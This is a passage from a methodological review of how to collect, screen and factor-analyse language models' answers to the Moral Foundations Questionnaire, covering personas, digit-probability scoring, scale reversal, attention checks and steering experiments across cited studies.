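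Such factors could arise because chance leads a model to give a few traditionalist answers early on and it then continues in character, which would be much like drawing a traditionalist from a population. They could also arise because the model just repeats numbers it has already given. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that if a superficial feature of the prompt produced the first answer, the consistency of later answers comes from how models continue a text and is not evidence of a trait.

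Item order can help separate these explanations. The MFQ-30's printed order rotates through the foundations, so neighboring items usually belong to different ones. A model that tends to repeat its last number would produce correlations between neighboring items, while a model that stays in character would produce correlations between items about the same concern, however far apart they are. If the researcher shuffles the items anew for each run, an item's position no longer depends on its content, and the two patterns become easy to tell apart.

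Asking all the items in one conversation can also make a scale look more consistent. Sühr and colleagues gave their 100 personas a 60-item personality questionnaire this way and again with each item in its own conversation. For Llama 2, Cronbach's alpha averaged .94 with a shared conversation and .85 with separate ones. The difference was smaller for GPT-4 (.92 and .90) and GPT-3.5 (.72 and .70). Two studies of the same model can therefore report different alphas only because they used different formats.

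The same researchers also ran the model without personas, fixing its first answer to one of the five options and having it answer the other 59 items in the same conversation. This is useful for measuring how much one early answer influences the rest. But the five possible first answers act like five personas, so the differences between them can span at most four dimensions.

Any other setting that varies between runs also makes respondents differ, as a persona does. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, put whole personality questionnaires into the prompt and drew a new temperature between 0 and 1 for each run. At a higher temperature, a model departs more often from its likeliest answer. If that answer is at the top of the scale, it can only move down. Scores on items whose likeliest answer is at the top will therefore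 tend to fall together in high-temperature runs, and the items will correlate for a reason unrelated to personality or morality. Keeping the temperature constant across runs avoids this.

Some models cannot answer the whole questionnaire at once. Andersen and Dichas gave six small open-weight models all 32 printed items in one prompt. Only Gemma 4 gave readable answers under both directions of the answer scale, and it answered at most 27 items.

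The table shows where covariance between items can come from in each design, if the researcher changes nothing else between runs.

| Sample | Each item in a fresh conversation | All items in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated runs | nowhere | the influence of earlier answers |
| One model, K personas | differences between personas, in at most K − 1 dimensions | differences between personas, and the influence of earlier answers |
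| N models | differences between models, in at most N − 1 dimensions | differences between models, and the influence of earlier answers |

### Fewer models than items

The derivation also applies to cross-model samples, with "model" in place of "persona". In an extreme case, Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models a questionnaire about coping with stress, and only two answered every item. A single component explained 100% of the variance, which they point out is the only possible result with two respondents.

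Standard confirmatory factor analysis requires a covariance matrix of full rank, which for the 30 scored items of the MFQ-30 needs at least 31 models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzed 29 models' answers to 428 questions from an academic exam for AI systems. It had to abandon confirmatory factor analysis because, without a full-rank matrix, the fit indices would have been invalid.

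Plisiecki and colleagues used factor analysis only when the models with complete answers outnumbered the items, and principal components otherwise. The MFQ-30 barely qualified, with 34 such models and 32 items, which matches the number on the printed form if its two attention checks are included. Correlations estimated from 34 respondents are very uncertain, and two items that are truly uncorrelated will often show a correlation as large as .3 in either direction. In the Norwegian sample, items from the same foundation correlate at only about .2 to .3 on average. The 34 models could therefore reveal five factors only if items correlated much more strongly across models than they do across people.

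Running each model more often makes its average answers more precise but adds no new respondents. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models answer 240 statements about typical chatbot behavior 30 times each. Contreras weighted the runs so that each model counted once, which gave an effective sample of 25. Repeating the analysis on the models' average answers produced nearly identical factors.

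With so few models, Contreras relied on replication instead of a large ratio of respondents to items. The factors from runs 1–15 closely matched those from runs 16–30, but both halves contained the same 25 models, so the match shows only that each model's answers were stable. In a harder test, Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, and at least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor each time. However, the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. Its similarity to the original was .61, on a measure where .95 counts as equivalent.

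Models are also related to each other in ways that survey respondents usually are not. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few pre-trained ones. Near-copies increase the number of respondents but add little information. The 50 models in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues came from 16 developers, but models from the same developer could still score very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the main component, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of any model.

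A researcher with only a dozen or so models can analyze the five foundation scores instead of the 30 items. Six models are enough for a full-rank correlation matrix of the five scores, though stable estimates require more. This analysis can show whether care and fairness scores correlate across models, as they do across people, but not whether the items form five foundations, because adding them up into foundation scores assumes that they do.

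### Individual or population?

Researchers disagree about whether one language model resembles a population or an individual. Peereboom and colleagues treat it as a population because it learns from text that many people wrote, and each response is a draw from the distribution it has learned. They concede that one could also see it as a single "average" individual, but point out that nobody can validate a questionnaire on one individual. They therefore collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models, to match 401 British participants.

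Their point about validation shows what researchers must assume to use factor analysis, not that the assumption is true. The argument from training data is stronger, but a population is more than a spread of answers to each question. Each member's answers are also related to one another, so a run can resemble a member only if something carries over from one item to the next. Researchers can test whether anything does only by asking the items in one conversation. The population view also requires enough variation, but some of GPT-4 Turbo's answers never changed, so Peereboom and colleagues had to leave it out of the factor analysis.

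Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, compare running a model repeatedly to asking one participant the same question many times. They argue that the spread of answers reflects the model's confidence in its response, not disagreement among people. They gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 1,000 times, with settings chosen for maximum variability. The variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than in the 19-country human sample used to develop the questionnaire, which makes the standard deviation about 7 to 11 times smaller.

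Low variance alone does not rule out factor analysis, because correlations adjust for each item's spread. Factor analysis can also be applied to repeated answers from a single participant. Psychologists sometimes do this with one person's answers over many days, but the resulting factors describe changes within that person, such as shifts in mood. This makes them hard to compare with the factors from a human survey, which describe differences between people. Lin adds that a researcher who counts 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants will get confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

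In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) treat each model as an individual. They gave the MFQ-30 and two other questionnaires to 17 models, asked each item separately and averaged over five runs. They left out factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha because both require a proper sample of individuals, and nobody has established what counts as one for language models. They note that personas could supply such a sample, but that the results might then depend on which personas the researcher picked. The example with a third persona shows that this can happen.

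They did, however, correlate scores across their 17 models, for instance to see whether models that score higher on authority also score higher on a form of sexism. This treats the models as a sample with meaningful differences between them, as a cross-model factor analysis does. Their objection is therefore strong against a factor analysis of one model's runs, but for a large cross-model sample, the number of models and how closely they are related are bigger obstacles.

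Some evidence suggests that models differ in the way such a sample requires. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had models rate words repeatedly on 14 scales. They separated the variance in the ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular reactions to particular words, and noise. The particular reactions made up 16.9% of the variance on average, and a model's reactions on 13 of the scales helped predict its reactions on the remaining one. If models differed only in how high they tend to rate everything, a cross-model analysis of the MFQ-30 would find only one general factor. These results make that less likely, although rating words is a different task from rating moral statements.

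Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers specify which differences the factors are supposed to explain. Testing whether a model has learned how moral concerns correlate in people requires personas, or repeated runs in which the items are asked in the same conversation. Many models are needed to test whether the questionnaire measures moral differences between models. Repeated runs that start a new conversation for each item can show only how consistent each answer is.

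## Collecting answers and screening out empty ones

A language model can return a complete and plausible set of MFQ scores even if its answers have little to do with the content of the items. Three of the six models in the Norwegian study by Andersen and Dichas gave such answers, and their average scores looked human. Whether a researcher notices depends on how they ask the questions, how they read the answers and what they check before computing scores.

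The six open-weight models were Google's Gemma 4 (the small E4B version), Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and two NorMistral models specialized for Norwegian. The Norwegian MFQ-30 scores answers from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, so each foundation's total ranges from 6 to 36.

### One item or the whole questionnaire

Asking each question in a separate conversation keeps a model's answers independent, which rules out a factor analysis of repeated runs. It also takes more calls and input tokens than putting all the questions in one prompt. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer 16 questions as each of 7,530 American survey respondents, rating how warmly that person felt toward various social groups. For Llama 3.3 70B, the single prompt took one call and 723 input tokens per respondent. Separate conversations took 16 calls and 4,288 tokens, and asking the questions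 one by one in a continuing conversation took 16 calls and 8,216 tokens.

How the questions were presented hardly affected how well the models predicted individual answers. Llama 3.3 70B's distribution of answers within demographic groups was about 8% closer to the human one when it was given all the questions at once. Small models varied more, and Gemma 3 4B came closest to the human distribution with separate conversations.

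Most of the models in the Norwegian study could not answer the whole list at once, and the three Qwen models gave no readable answers, so Andersen and Dichas relied on separate conversations.

### Sampled answers or digit probabilities

The simplest way to collect an answer is to let the model write one and extract the number. When Andersen and Dichas tried this, NorMistral wrote Norwegian prose and Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly repeated one digit. They switched to reading the scores that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes anything. They kept only the scores for the digits 1 to 6, converted them to probabilities p₁ to p₆ that sum to 1, and took the weighted average:

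item score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅ + 6·p₆

If a model gives the answers 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of .1, .6 and .3, its score is the weighted average, 4.2. Reading the probabilities once gives the value that the average of many sampled answers would approach. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, compared this method with sampling on the MFQ-30, drawing each answer 50 times from some of the models they tested. The two methods gave similar figures for how much the answers varied.

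However, a serious weakness of this method is that it produces a score even when the model was about to refuse. The six probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, even if the model had only a 2% chance of starting with a digit. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely first option letter with the answer the model went on to write, using 414 opinion questions. The two differed 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but not all. These are old models, and larger ones did better, but the Norwegian study's models were also small.

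In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they simulated 32 million answers to political surveys. They varied the order of the options and whether they had index labels, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was .27 for first-token probabilities and .74 when the software forced the model to write one of the valid options. Probability methods also produced more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models.

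Restricting a model to valid options hides the cases where it would have refused to answer. A sensible procedure is to collect free text for a sample of items first, see how often the model answers, and then restrict the output. Researchers who use probabilities should report the total probability of the answer digits before rescaling.

The text just before the answer also affects the response. NorMistral-7B almost always answered 1 until Andersen and Dichas ended the prompt with "Svar:" (Norwegian for "Answer:"). They tried four such endings on two models, and the ranking of the five foundations stayed much the same. Concordance, where 1 means identical rankings, was .96 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and .76 for NorMistral-7B. But both models later failed the attention check, so a stable ranking is not evidence that a model is responding to the items.

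### The direction of the scale

Many models favor certain digits or positions in a list. Kreutner and colleagues report that all nine models in an earlier experiment chose an option more often when it came last instead of first, and Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling the two options of a driving dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's choice.

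Researchers use the word "reversed" for two different tests:

- Reordering lists the options from last to first, but each number keeps its meaning. It exposes a preference for a position in the list, but a model that always writes 4 passes perfectly.
- Renumbering attaches the numbers to the opposite labels, so that 1 means "strongly agree". It exposes a preference for a digit.

Andersen and Dichas reversed the scale's numbering and converted each reversed answer d back to 7 − d. Averaging the answers from the two scales can remove a digit preference. Suppose a model's answer based on content alone would be t, and its bias adds b to the digit it gives. On the normal scale the score is t + b. On the reversed scale the model gives (7 − t) + b, which converts back to t − b. The average is t if b is the same on both scales, which nobody has verified.

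Gemma 4's care total was 34.7 with the normal scale and averaged 33.0 across the normal and reversed scales, so the reversed total must have been about 31.3. Repeating only one version would not have revealed this difference of more than three points.

Models may also favor the middle option on the MFQ-2's scale, which the MFQ-30's scale lacks. Kreutner and colleagues report that two-thirds of the models they tested chose the middle significantly more often when a five-point scale offered one.

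### Rewording, reordering and repeating

Jung and colleagues measured how often 17 models kept the same answer after inessential changes to the prompt. They rephrased every item, reordered the answer options, and changed the end of the prompt from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". Their appendix gives each model's results on the MFQ-30, and the table shows the averages.

| Change | Answers unchanged, average | Lowest model | Highest model |
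|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased items | 63% | 41% (Gemma 3 12B) | 85% (Centaur) |
| Reordered options | 58% | 40% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 72% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Changed punctuation | 88% | 61% (Gemma 3 1B) | 97% (three models) |

The models ran at their default temperatures, so some answers would have changed by chance even with identical prompts. The punctuation result gives a rough idea of how many. Reordering the options changed far more answers, even though the options kept the same meaning. The measure counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 0 to 5, so foundation scores may be steadier than these percentages suggest.

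Rephrasing can change an item's meaning slightly, so Jung and colleagues recruited 150 Americans to answer both versions, and kept 144 after attention checks. No model was unusually inconsistent on the MFQ-30 compared with these people. But the researchers counted a model as unusual only if its consistency fell more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the human lower quartile, so a model could pass and still be less consistent than most people. They collected no human data for the other two changes and relied on earlier research in which people's answers barely changed.

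The number of repeats a study needs depends on the model. Costa and colleagues asked every question ten times at a temperature of 0.1. The typical standard deviation across repeats was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for DeepSeek V3. Averaging ten answers gives DeepSeek V3's mean a standard error of about 0.1. After ten repeats, extra runs are more useful for testing new wordings and the reversed scale.

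### Refusals and unreadable answers

A missing number can mean that the model refused, that it answered in words, or that the software failed to find the number. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, flagged 4.3% of its main trials as refusals and left them unscored. But in 118 of the 121 flagged answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model discussed the dilemma but declined to give a number. Researchers should therefore save the full text of each answer and count each kind of missing answer separately.

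Missing answers also change who is in the sample. Costa and colleagues got 1,924 unreadable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and four from GPT-4.1, often because the model began with "As a ..." before giving its rating. They asked again, and if a persona still lacked a valid answer to any item, they removed that persona for that model, so different models ended up with different sets of personas. If a model refuses mostly when it plays religious conservatives, for example, this procedure removes the respondents who would show how purity relates to the other foundations.

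Scoring refusals as zero is worse. Suppose a model refuses every item in 10% of runs, and in the rest its answers to different items are uncorrelated, each with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.7. With refusals coded as 0, the covariance between any two items is .1 × .9 × 4² = 1.44 and each item's variance is 1.44 + .9 × 0.49 = 1.88. Every pair of items then correlates at .77, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor caused entirely by the refusals.

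### Attention checks

The questionnaire's two check items can detect answers that ignore content. Andersen and Dichas required 3 or less on the relevance of being good at math and 4 or more on whether it is better to do good than to do bad. Since they asked the items separately, a model's chance of passing is the product of two probabilities:

P(pass) = P(math item ≤ 3) × P(good item ≥ 4)

A model that always gives the same digit cannot pass, because no digit is both at most 3 and at least 4. One that picks digits at random passes 25% of the time.

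The 1,282 Norwegians had already been through a milder screening, and 92.2% of them passed this rule. The researchers excluded any model with a lower chance of passing. Any threshold between 37.2% and 93.8% would have excluded the same models, since no model in any condition had a chance in that range. A stricter rule requiring exactly 1 and 6 would have been unreasonable, as only 33% of people met it.

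With the normal scale, Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed, while Qwen2.5-1.5B and both NorMistral models failed. With the scale reversed, Qwen3-8B fell from 99% to 30%. It had apparently been responding to the digits rather than their labels, which the normal scale alone would not have revealed. However, a persona describing an ordinary Norwegian brought it back to about 98%.

Two check items are enough to reject a model whose probabilities are known, but not to screen individual sampled runs, because a quarter of random runs would pass both. With four such items, only one in 16 would pass. The added items should depend on content, as these two do. Jung and colleagues screened people with items such as an instruction to answer "slightly disagree", but a model can follow such an instruction and still answer the moral items without regard to their content.

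### Distance from the human average

To compare whole profiles, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's five foundation totals, μ is the human averages, and S is the table of variances and covariances among the human totals. Dividing by S, in effect, makes a difference count for less if people often differ in that way. For example, care and fairness correlate at .61 among Norwegians. If we use only these two foundations, a model one standard deviation above average on both has a d² of 2 / (1 + .61) = 1.2. A model one standard deviation above average on care and one below on fairness has a d² of 2 / (1 − .61) = 5.1, because few people score high on care and low on fairness.

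For scale, the average d² of the human respondents is almost exactly 5 with five foundations. The Norwegian averages are 26.7 for care, 27.0 for fairness, 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity. Using these averages and the published standard deviations and correlations, we can calculate d² for imaginary respondents who ignore the questions.

| Respondent | d² | Chance of passing the attention check |
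|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 to everything | 2.0 | 0% |
| Gemma 4, reversed scale | 2.80 | above 92.2% |
| Picks digits at random (average of many runs) | 3.8 | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B, reversed scale | 4.42 | above 92.2% |
| Answers 5 to everything | 4.7 | 0% |
| Gemma 4, normal scale | 5.42 | above 92.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, normal scale | 8.98 | above 92.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, normal scale | 11.59 | 99% |

Answering 4 to every item gives a profile closer to the Norwegian average than any attentive model's, because the human averages are fairly near the middle of the scale. This is why the three failing models looked human, and d² is meaningful only for models that have passed an attention check.

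Reversing the scale roughly halved the distance for both Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B, with the questions unchanged. Averaging each model's scores over the two directions gives 3.65 for Gemma 4 and 6.26 for Qwen3-14B. A difference between two models therefore supports a claim that one is more human-like only if it is larger than the difference caused by reversing the scale. The models must also be tested with the same prompt ending, because changing the ending shifted the totals too.

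### What empty answers do to a factor analysis

If a model gives an item the same answer in every run, the item has no variance, and its correlations are undefined because the formula divides by zero. The software will stop or drop the item. In Costa and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a persona scored exactly 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, each with a standard error of 0.00, so those scores had no variation to analyze. Dropping constant items may let the analysis run, but three items don't measure the same foundation that six items measured in people.

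Some respondents give the same answer to every item, but the answer differs between respondents. For example, one persona answers 3 throughout and another answers 4. In a sample made up of such respondents, all items correlate perfectly, Cronbach's alpha is 1 for every foundation, and a single factor explains all the variance. Mixing a few of them with attentive respondents raises all the correlations and makes a general factor look stronger. The MFQ-30 has no reverse-scored items to counteract this.

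Nearly flat answers are harder to spot because the analysis still runs normally. Suppose a model answers each of two items with a 4 in 97 of 100 runs and a 5 in the other three. If the 5s never fall in the same run, the items correlate at −.03. If both items get a 5 in one run, the correlation is .31, about the average correlation between items of the same foundation in people. A single run can decide whether two items seem to belong together, so researchers should check how often each answer occurs before examining loadings.

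### What to report

- The exact model version, the date, the temperature and whether reasoning was on.
- The full prompt, including its language and ending, and whether items came separately or together and in what order.
- How the answers became numbers and, for digit probabilities, the total probability of the digits before rescaling.
- Scores for each scale direction as well as their average, and whether "reversed" means reordered or renumbered.
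- The number of runs and of different wordings.
- Refusals, answers without a number and extraction failures, counted by item and persona, with how the analysis treated them.
- The attention items, the passing rule, and the pass rates of models and people.
- How often each answer occurred for each item, and every item or respondent left out.

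## Running the factor analysis and reading the results

Hardly anyone has run an item-level factor analysis on language models' MFQ answers. Most studies only combine the items into foundation scores using the published key, as Abdulhai and colleagues did for GPT-3 and PaLM and Aksoy did for four models in eight languages. Scoring this way means assuming that the six items for each foundation measure the same thing.

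Three studies examined correlations in models' answers to the moral foundations instruments, and only one of them worked with individual items.

| Study | Instrument | Respondents | What they correlated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdurahman and colleagues | MFQ-2 | 1,000 runs of GPT-3.5 | six foundation scores | pattern differs from people's |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | MFQ-30 | 34 models | 32 items | two factors |
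| Kirgis | vignettes | 21 models, or possibly six companies | six foundation averages | binding foundations correlate, care and fairness do not |

No published study appears to have run a confirmatory test of the MFQ-30's five factors, or the MFQ-2's six, on a language model's item-level answers. Most evidence on how such tests turn out comes from questionnaires about personality, motivation and social attitudes.

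### The steps of the analysis

After screening out empty answers, the researcher checks how much each item varies and removes items that never do. The next check is factorability, meaning whether the items share enough variance to be worth factoring. Peereboom and colleagues used two standard tests for this. Bartlett's test checks whether all the correlations could be zero apart from chance. With hundreds of rows it is easy to pass, since a few real correlations are enough. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin index (KMO) is stricter. It compares each correlation r with the partial correlation q that remains between two items after accounting for all the others:

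KMO = Σr² / (Σr² + Σq²)

If many items depend on one factor, the other items explain most of the correlation between any two of them, so the partial correlation q is small. Six items that all correlate at .3 have partial correlations of .14 and a KMO of .83. If items correlate only in isolated pairs, q equals r and KMO is .5. The usual minimum for KMO is .6.

The researcher then fits the theory's model and its rivals to the language model's answers and to the human data. The software may fail to converge, or it may return an improper solution, such as two factors that correlate above 1. The researcher should report either failure, but neither proves that the answers lack structure, because the five-factor model also failed to converge for the Dutch-speaking students in Ghent.

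An exploratory analysis comes next, to see which items do go together. To compare a factor from the language model with a factor from people, researchers use the congruence coefficient:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are an item's loadings in the two data sets, and two factors count as equivalent if their coefficient is .95 or more. A middling coefficient is only weak evidence that the factors are similar. For example, if a human factor loads .6 on 15 of the 30 items and zero on the others, while the model has one general factor that loads .6 on all 30, the coefficient is still .71.

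The strictest comparison fits one factor model to people and the language model together and tests whether they share its parameters (measurement invariance). If the loadings are equal, researchers can compare how the factors relate to other variables. Comparing average scores also requires equal intercepts, meaning that a person and a language model at the same level of a factor would give the same average answer to each item. Researchers normally run this test only if the factor model fits each group separately. Neither Peereboom and colleagues nor Sühr and colleagues reached this step with their personality questionnaires. Reporting that a language model is "higher on care than Americans" assumes equal intercepts, which nobody appears to have shown for the MFQ.

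### Repeated runs of one model

The MFQ evidence here comes from Abdurahman and colleagues, who compared the correlations and partial correlations among GPT-3.5's six MFQ-2 scores with those in the 19-country human sample. Both patterns differed substantially, and the researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 poorly reproduces the relationships psychologists have established among moral concerns.

GPT-3.5's correlations are hard to interpret because its scores vary so little, with variances 43 to 121 times smaller than people's. If people's scores on a foundation have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, GPT-3.5's would have one of about 0.07 to 0.12. Each score is the mean of six answers, so changing one answer by one point changes the score by 0.17. A typical run therefore differs from the average by less than the effect of one such change, and the correlations depend on which of these rare changes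 happen to occur in the same run. The variance comparison is also of foundation scores, not individual items.

Peereboom and colleagues did run the item-level test, although on personality. They gave 365 British participants and the GPT models the HEXACO-60, which measures six broad traits, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which measures four unpleasant ones, such as sadistic cruelty. On the dark scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both passed Bartlett's test but fell below the minimum for KMO, so there was nothing to factor. On the HEXACO-60, both models passed the two tests, and the researchers fitted the six-trait model:

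- For people, the fit was mediocre, with a CFI of .75, an RMSEA of .07 and an SRMR of .08.
- For GPT-3.5, the solution was improper, with correlations between factors above 1.
- For GPT-4, the analysis did not converge.

The exploratory analysis was more informative. In the human data, items mostly grouped by trait, with one extra factor and some items that didn't fit the pattern. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whichever trait they measured. A likely cause is that runs differed in how readily the model agreed with statements in general, since agreeing raises the score on ordinary items and lowers it on reversed ones. On the MFQ, which has no reversed items, the same tendency to agree would look like a general concern with morality.

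Peereboom and colleagues had varied the temperature between runs, which can create correlations by itself. They therefore collected another 401 responses from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures. They found no sensible structure in these responses either, so varying the temperature was not the only problem.

Their study also shows how foundation scores could mislead. In people, honesty–humility correlates negatively with the four dark traits, from −.33 to −.57. In GPT-4 the correlations were weaker, from −.22 to −.24, but had the right sign. A researcher who had only the totals could have taken this as evidence that the questionnaires work on GPT-4, even though its item answers formed mostly arbitrary groups. (GPT-3.5's correlations were about +.41, which would have raised suspicion.)

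All these results come from OpenAI models released by early 2024. Newer models may have more coherent answers, but not necessarily more varied ones.

### Differences between models

The only item-level factor analysis of the MFQ-30 is reported in one line of an appendix to the 50-model study by Plisiecki and colleagues, who analyzed each of their 45 questionnaires separately before combining them. Parallel analysis of the 34 models with complete answers suggested two factors. The first factor's squared loadings averaged 23.5% of an item's variance, which was 70.9% of the total for both factors. The second factor's averaged about 9.6%. Because the rotation let the factors correlate, the 23.5% and 9.6% are not separate shares of the variance.

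People's answers could easily give two factors instead of five as well, so finding two in a model's answers isn't necessarily a failure. If the six items of each foundation are treated as interchangeable, the Norwegian correlations imply that the first principal component of the 30 items would explain about 21% of the variance and the second about 9%. Every later component would explain less variance than a single item contributes, so parallel analysis would keep two components even in a very large sample.

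The sizes for people and models look alike, although component sizes and factor sizes are not strictly comparable, and a sample of 34 tends to inflate the largest factors. Which items load on each factor matters more, but the appendix summary gives only the sizes. Care and fairness items might load on one factor and the binding items on the other, as in people. The factors might instead separate relevance items from agreement items, or socially approved items from the rest. Plisiecki and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check the loadings.

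Random noise probably weakened the correlations, because each model answered each item only once, at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers happened to ask three items from anxiety questionnaires twice with identical prompts, and the two sets of answers correlated at only .55. If MFQ answers are equally noisy, a true correlation of .5 between two items would appear as about .28. Averaging each model's answers to an item over several runs would reduce the noise.

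The study's main result, the single component with 47.1% of the variance, comes from an analysis of 45 scores, one for each questionnaire and weighted by that questionnaire's first factor. It means that models which differ on one questionnaire tend to differ in a related way on many others, and 32 of the 45 scores correlate above .50 in absolute value with the component. It does not mean that the MFQ-30's items have one dimension. The six questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues single out as most strongly related cover topics such as empathy, mindfulness and emotional control, and do not include the MFQ-30.

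The researchers named the component the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. They based this interpretation on three kinds of evidence. First, items about bodily symptoms and distress tended to correlate positively with the component. Second, when the researchers told models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61%. A score built from the items on which disagreement fell most had a correlation of .86 with the component. Third, three psychology students rated 289 items without seeing any model's answers. Items about inner life correlated more positively with the component, and socially desirable items more negatively, even after adjusting for the other ratings. Social desirability had the larger effect (−.41, against .23 for inner life, in standardized units). The six rated properties together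 explained 22.1% of the differences among items in their correlation with the component, which leaves much about it unexplained.

Most MFQ items state a belief or judgment rather than claim an experience. The students also rated each item on this distinction, and their ratings were almost unrelated to the component (−.05). Models' willingness to claim feelings should therefore matter less on the MFQ than on an anxiety scale. Social desirability is harder to dismiss, since it is easy to approve of a statement like "compassion is the most crucial virtue". A researcher could test this by having people rate the desirability of all 30 items and checking whether those ratings predict the loadings on the first factor.

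Kirgis used the vignettes and correlated each foundation's average wrongness ratings across models. The strongest rank correlations were among loyalty, authority and purity, which the theory groups together as the binding foundations. Care correlated strongly with purity and authority but not with fairness, although the theory groups care and fairness together as the individualizing foundations. Kirgis suggests that every company works to prevent toxic output, whatever its models' other values. In the Norwegian questionnaire data, by comparison, care correlates at .61 with fairness and .18 with authority.

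Kirgis's paper is inconsistent about how many respondents these correlations rest on, which affects how much weight they deserve. The text describes a mean score for each model, which would give 21 respondents. But the caption of the correlation chart refers to model providers, of which there are six, and an appendix describes 16 sets of responses to 100 questions instead of 21 sets to 116. To be significant at the 5% level, a rank correlation must reach about .44 with 21 independent respondents, .50 with 16, and .89 with six. Models from the same company also resemble each other in this study, so even 21 models would provide less information than 21 unrelated ones.

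The scoring method also differed between companies. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results. For the others, Kirgis averaged ten answers. As written, the formula does not rescale the three probabilities to sum to 1, so if they sum to 0.95, the score is about 5% too low. This lowers those models' scores on every foundation, which raises all the correlations. The effect is probably small, and the weak link between care and fairness suggests that it is not the main cause of the correlations. Averaging repeated answers for every model would remove the error.

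### The order of the averages, and steering from inside

Andersen and Dichas compared the order of the five foundation averages. Norwegians score higher on care and fairness than on any of the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity). Gemma 4 has the same order, but the gap between the two groups of foundations is about 11 points, compared with 5 for Norwegians. The two Qwen3 models that passed the attention check have a different order, with average purity scores within or above the range of care and fairness. Qwen3-14B averages 26.7 on purity, compared with 20.0 for Norwegians.

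Andersen and Dichas discuss this as a comparison of structure, but the order of averages is independent of the correlations that factor analysis uses. If every Norwegian scored 7 points higher on purity, purity would rise from last place to level with fairness, but no correlation would change. So neither Gemma 4's order nor Qwen3's is evidence about whether that model's answers form two groups.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether loyalty is separate inside the model. Andersen and Dichas took Gemma 4's internal activations for a sentence about loyalty and a sentence about betrayal, subtracted one set from the other, and added five times the difference to the model's activations while it answered. They then repeated the experiment, subtracting the same amount instead of adding it. If loyalty were separate, only the loyalty total should change much.

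| Gemma 4 | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Loyalty minus betrayal | −2.9 | −2.8 | +4.7 | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Both directions lowered care and fairness and raised the other three foundations, so much of the effect was a general flattening of the profile, as the researchers point out. Subtracting one direction from the other removes what they have in common and leaves a rise of 4 to 5 points in all three binding foundations and a drop of nearly 3 in both individualizing ones. Flattening alone also cannot explain why steering toward loyalty left it above care.

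This looks like the two groups found in people, but the evidence is limited to one pair of sentences and one run in each direction. A second vector, meant to strengthen care and fairness, lowered care by 6 points and raised the binding foundations by 6 to 8. In the two Qwen3 models, steering toward loyalty left all five foundation totals within 0.13 points of each other.

### Persona samples

Personas are the most promising source of data for a five- or six-factor test because they can supply hundreds of respondents who differ in describable ways. Several researchers have collected such data with the MFQ, but there appears to be no published factor analysis of the items.

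The ratings that Costa and colleagues published would allow a factor analysis. Each of their 15 models answered the 30 scored items as 100 personas, which is enough for a full-rank correlation matrix. The ratings also vary enough between personas, with a standard deviation that averaged 0.66 to 1.04 points per item, depending on the model. Averaging the ten repeats should limit noise to around 2% of the variance.

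A researcher should analyze each model separately, because stacking all 15 into one table of 1,500 rows would count the same 100 personas 15 times and mix differences between personas with differences between models. With 100 respondents, a single correlation has a standard error of about .1, so the analysis could detect a broad division between individualizing and binding items more easily than fine distinctions between neighboring foundations. Costa and colleagues asked only the scored items, so there are no attention checks for screening the answers.

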